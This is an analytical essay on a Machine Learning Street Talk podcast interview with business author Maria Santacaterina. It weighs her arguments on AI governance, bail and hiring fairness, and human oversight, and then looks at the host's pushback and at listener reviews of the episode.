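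Driving is a harder case for her. In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds in other cities, requiring a human driver in every car would mean more injuries. But the cars also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. The same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

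She could reply that people disagree about what a good bail decision is, whereas nearly everyone agrees on what a good car journey is. That is a better reply than saying she was talking about healthcare, justice and business. A judge who jails more people prevents some crimes but also locks up more people who would have done nothing wrong, and no data can determine how many of those detentions are justified to prevent one crime. That is a good reason to keep a person responsible for bail policy however accurate the predictions get, but a much weaker reason to keep one responsible for routine business decisions, such as whether an invoice matches an order.

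The chapter on "GPT-laziness Syndrome" may have been about users who let a chatbot do their thinking. The best evidence on this so far comes from schools. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), Education Week reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently.

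This supports a mild version of the worry. Unlike schools, employers usually care more about getting a report than about what the employee learns from writing it, at least until they need someone who can tell that a report is wrong. Kaya and Bogers mention an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when a high-quality AI helped them, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Judges seem to behave differently. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first got a risk assessment tool, but later relied on it less.

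### What a board would have to decide

Santacaterina is right to call for ethics before design, because some choices in these systems are moral and cannot be settled with any amount of data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* lists three: whether to predict anything, which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy. In the invented hiring example, the company chose the wrong outcome to predict before anyone wrote any code. Choosing the cut-off is also a value judgement, because a lower one lets more unsuitable people through and a higher one turns more suitable people away.

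But a board that wants to be fair still has to choose which kind of fairness to build in. Suppose a risk tool flags 70% of people who go on to reoffend and 20% of people who don't, in each of two districts. If 40 of every 100 defendants in one district reoffend, the tool flags 28 of them and 12 others, so 70% of its flags are correct. If only 20 of every 100 reoffend in the other district, it flags 14 of them and 16 others, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that when reoffending rates differ between groups, a model generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. The account of justice that Santacaterina takes from Huxley doesn't specify which to choose.

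Some problems also appear only after a system is in use. No single employer could have seen that pymetrics was rejecting the same people everywhere. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that people have to judge a system's harms in the organisation that uses it, because its statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to anyone. So a board that settles its values before building a system also has to keep checking for harm once the system is in use.

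Speakers Associates, the agency that books Santacaterina's talks, advertises "practical tests for the human-AI boundary" and a set of questions for boards to ask before they approve a system, but its page doesn't list the tests or the questions. In the notes and the preface, she calls for stronger governance but doesn't say who should decide, what test they should use, or what power they should have to stop a system.

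Responsibility for a hiring decision can easily become unclear. In the pymetrics system, the vendor built the model, the employer picked the employees it learned from, and a recruiter acted on the result, so each could hold another responsible. Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily solve this. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made bail judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, possibly because they expected less blame if the decision went wrong.

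Lawyers are trying to hold directors responsible for some of this. Montagnani and Passador (2026) write in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that the EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly but creates an expectation that companies will oversee their systems, keep decisions traceable and assess risks in advance. Hinks (2026) reports in *Directors ‘should be liable’ for AI boardroom use* that they want directors to lose some of their legal protection if they can't show that they understood and documented AI's part in a board decision.

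The choice of test matters just as much, since pymetrics passed on its overall figures but failed when tested position by position. Given the studies above, a board could reasonably ask for results for each job, regular checks of a sample of rejected applicants, and a record of how the reviewers' overrides turned out.

Some governments have been more specific than Santacaterina about the power to stop a system. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a designated person question and override their output. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with both the authority and the competence to overrule the system.

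A company can lose competence without noticing, and Santacaterina's condition that technology must not undermine human capabilities matters most in practice here. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of about 2,400 applications each, far more than the employer's staff could read. A board can give someone the authority to switch off a screening system, but that person also needs enough trained recruiters, or a simpler way of choosing whom to interview, to keep hiring while it is off.

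## Tim Scarfe's role and the response of listeners

According to the show notes on Metacast, Scarfe agreed with Santacaterina about governance and human agency, and also that AI should extend what people can do, not replace them. MLST attributes her more contentious claims, such as those about meaning and AGI, to her alone.

Scarfe's agreement with Santacaterina on these points is not evidence that he accepts her argument about machine understanding. Someone who thought language models understood every word they read could still want laws on AI and a doctor who makes the final decision. Connor Leahy, who takes the prospect of AGI far more seriously than Santacaterina does, also talked about governance on the show that spring, including the need for competent and incorruptible institutions. MLST's summary mentions no disagreement between Scarfe and Santacaterina, but it is so short that it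 could easily have left one out.

Scarfe may have shaped the interview more than the summary suggests. The long opening on life and agency suits Santacaterina's views, but agency was also a subject Scarfe often returned to. It came up in three of the five interviews before hers, with Leahy, Thomas Parr and Philip Ball, and Machine Learning Street Talk describes the Ball episode as one of Scarfe's favourites.

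### Diverse views and hard questions

MLST says it believes in "intellectual diversity in AI". It explained what this meant for its guests in April 2024, in the notes to a bonus episode with Leahy. The episode collected footage from the day Leahy debated a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc) who goes by Beff Jezos online. The e/acc movement wants technology to advance as fast as possible, which Leahy thinks could end in catastrophe.

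Machine Learning Street Talk added a disclaimer that the episode did not endorse e/acc or "AGI agential existential risk", presumably the danger that an AI acting on its own goals could wipe out humanity. The hosts called both views "quite extreme" and wrote, "We seek diverse views on the channel."

Under that policy, inviting a guest does not mean endorsing their views. Santacaterina also brought a position missing from the Leahy debate, as she doubts that AI will ever match people. Leahy and the accelerationists both expect it to become enormously powerful and disagree about how to respond.

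Her episode has no disclaimer. The hosts may have found her views less extreme, or they may have had no reason to distance themselves from a business author. But her question in the preface about an unstoppable superintelligence is close to the worry they had just called extreme. It is also hard to reconcile with her doubts about AGI, so it would have been a good point for Scarfe to press. MLST doesn't mention it in the summary.

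The show has kept inviting people who disagree with one another. Hopper's list of 100 episodes of Machine Learning Street Talk, from October 2024 to November 2026, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and the physicist Stephen Wolfram on existential risk, Leahy again, and researchers from Apollo Research on how they test AI for hidden goals. Sceptics also appear, in episodes such as "Why Scaling Prediction Cannot Create Intelligence". Santacaterina is not on the list, but some episodes cover her themes. In January 2026, for example, MLST released a special edition on the failure of brain metaphors, along with an interview with Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher who studies how neuroscientists simplify the brain.

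Inviting varied guests doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge them. When Yudkowsky met Wolfram, each could challenge the other. In June 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus likewise appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, who both take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. Only Scarfe was there to challenge Santacaterina, so the quality of the argument depended much more on him.

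Scarfe has argued hard with an outsider at least one other time. In December 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) advertised a "no-holds-barred debate" with Mike Israetel, a sports scientist and fitness entrepreneur who calls himself a "dilettante" in AI. They discussed many of the same topics, including whether AI understands anything, whether it could be conscious and what would happen to human work. The references for that episode include Searle's Chinese room. MLST's description of the Santacaterina interview is much gentler and doesn't suggest a debate.

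Scarfe's opinions could explain some of the difference. Israetel's episode is titled "I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix", which suggests he does not share Santacaterina's doubts. One listener quoted on Rephonic's page for Machine Learning Street Talk complains that the host "is just against LLMs" (large language models). If the listener is even partly right, Scarfe would have found more to attack in an enthusiast's case than in Santacaterina's. But this is one listener's impression, and the two interviews were nineteen months apart, so Scarfe may also have changed how he runs the show.

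### A hostile review

A listener in Great Britain reviewed the interview on Apple Podcasts under the heading "Generally good but episode with Maria was awful". Chartable, a podcast statistics site, dates the review to 8 May 2024, two days after the episode came out. The reviewer generally likes hearing from people outside the field and accepts that AI has dangers, but objects to how Santacaterina argued and how little Scarfe did about it.

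According to the reviewer, Santacaterina stated her position "with complete certainty and no reasoned arguments at all". The charge of certainty is plausible, because in MLST's summary she says, without any date or condition, that machines cannot fully replicate human intelligence, although she is more careful in the preface. The charge that she gave no arguments looks exaggerated, because even the summary includes one reason, the complexity of the human mind. That reason is weak without further support, and a listener could easily have heard it as a bare assertion.

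The reviewer also says that Santacaterina spoke about areas she clearly knew nothing about, but doesn't identify a mistake. The charge is believable for the technology, given her commercial background and the preface's description of algorithms, but less so for the half hour on organisations, which she knows from work.

The reviewer also calls it "ridiculous" to argue, as Santacaterina apparently did, that people can write without thinking, and objects that her subconscious must be working hard. The review is too brief to show what she meant, but the two may have disagreed mainly about what "thinking" means. A person typing a routine email may not consciously choose each word, though their brain is still doing a good deal of work.

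If Santacaterina did make this argument, it could help her case, because if people can produce sentences without thinking, a chatbot's sentences don't prove that it thinks. The reviewer's objection is a decent answer to that, though the reviewer may not have intended it as one. If unconscious work counts as thinking, a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't show that it isn't thinking. Santacaterina would need to find some other difference between the brain's unconscious work and the machine's.

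The most serious allegation is that she said China's autocracy was no different from the democratic West. MLST doesn't mention China in its notes or chapter titles, so the allegation rests entirely on the reviewer's account. If she said this, she was wrong, because voters in a democracy can remove a government that abuses surveillance, and journalists can expose the abuse without going to prison.

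She may have said something narrower, such as that Western companies also track and score people. That would be a reasonable claim, and an irritated listener might remember it as one about whole political systems. Her preface criticises companies for collecting personal data indiscriminately, and surveillance also comes up in her Love & Philosophy interview, *Remembering Human Resilience in the age of A.I. with Maria Santacaterina*, which has a chapter called "The Dangers of Oversimplification and Surveillance". But she may have said exactly what the reviewer reports, which anyone with the recording could check.

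The recording would also help to assess the reviewer's last criticism, that "the pushback was pretty pathetic". MLST's summary is consistent with that criticism, since the only exchanges it attributes to both speakers are friendly. But an interviewer can agree with a guest's conclusions and still question her reasons closely, and a summary would probably include the conclusions and leave out the questions. The reviewer also calls Santacaterina "arrogant", a judgement about her manner on which listeners could reasonably disagree.

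### How much one review can show

Chartable lists 16 reviews of the show, and this is the only one about Santacaterina. Fourteen of the other reviewers wrote before her episode came out, so they couldn't have commented on it. The remaining reviewer, writing in September 2024, objected to "product promotion webinars". MLST's notes for her episode link to her book but list no sponsor, and the notes for Ball, Parr and Chris Bishop promote their books in the same way.

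The show's overall rating doesn't show how listeners received this episode either, because it covers the podcast's whole run. Rephonic's page from early 2026 gives Machine Learning Street Talk 4.8 out of 5 from 706 ratings. People who feel strongly are also more likely to write a review, so a listener who thought the interview was fairly good probably didn't write one. One angry review shows that the episode badly annoyed somebody, but not how most of the audience took it.

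Listeners had complained about MLST's guests before. In a February 2024 review on Chartable, a US listener called Scarfe "a great host usually" but said he too often invited guests who didn't know how to debate, and named Leahy as an example. In April the same listener advised others to skip the Leahy episodes. Leahy and Santacaterina are on opposite sides of the argument about AGI, so the complaints about guests haven't all been directed at one side. A later reviewer, on Rephonic's page, criticised Scarfe's moderation of the Yudkowsky and Wolfram conversation, which is closer to the complaint about weak pushback. Still, a few unhappy listeners among hundreds of raters don't establish a general fault in his interviewing.

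Santacaterina has had a warmer reception from other hosts. Andrea Hiott, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who hosts Love & Philosophy, talked with her about *Adaptive Resilience* for well over an hour, in what the episode description calls a "riveting conversation". They spent nearly nineteen minutes on human values in technology and about ten on ethics and governance. Hiott describes her podcast as a search for connections across traditional divides, so it suits someone who brings the humanities to AI, but it is not an obvious place for tough questioning.

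On The Only Constant, Lasse Rindom and Santacaterina discussed the risks and opportunities of AI, privacy and the need to adapt technology to people. The programme promotes the episode as a "must-listen". These descriptions are advertisements and don't report listeners' opinions or any challenge from the hosts. The invitations show that two other interviewers thought her ideas worth an episode, but they are very little evidence that the ideas are correct.
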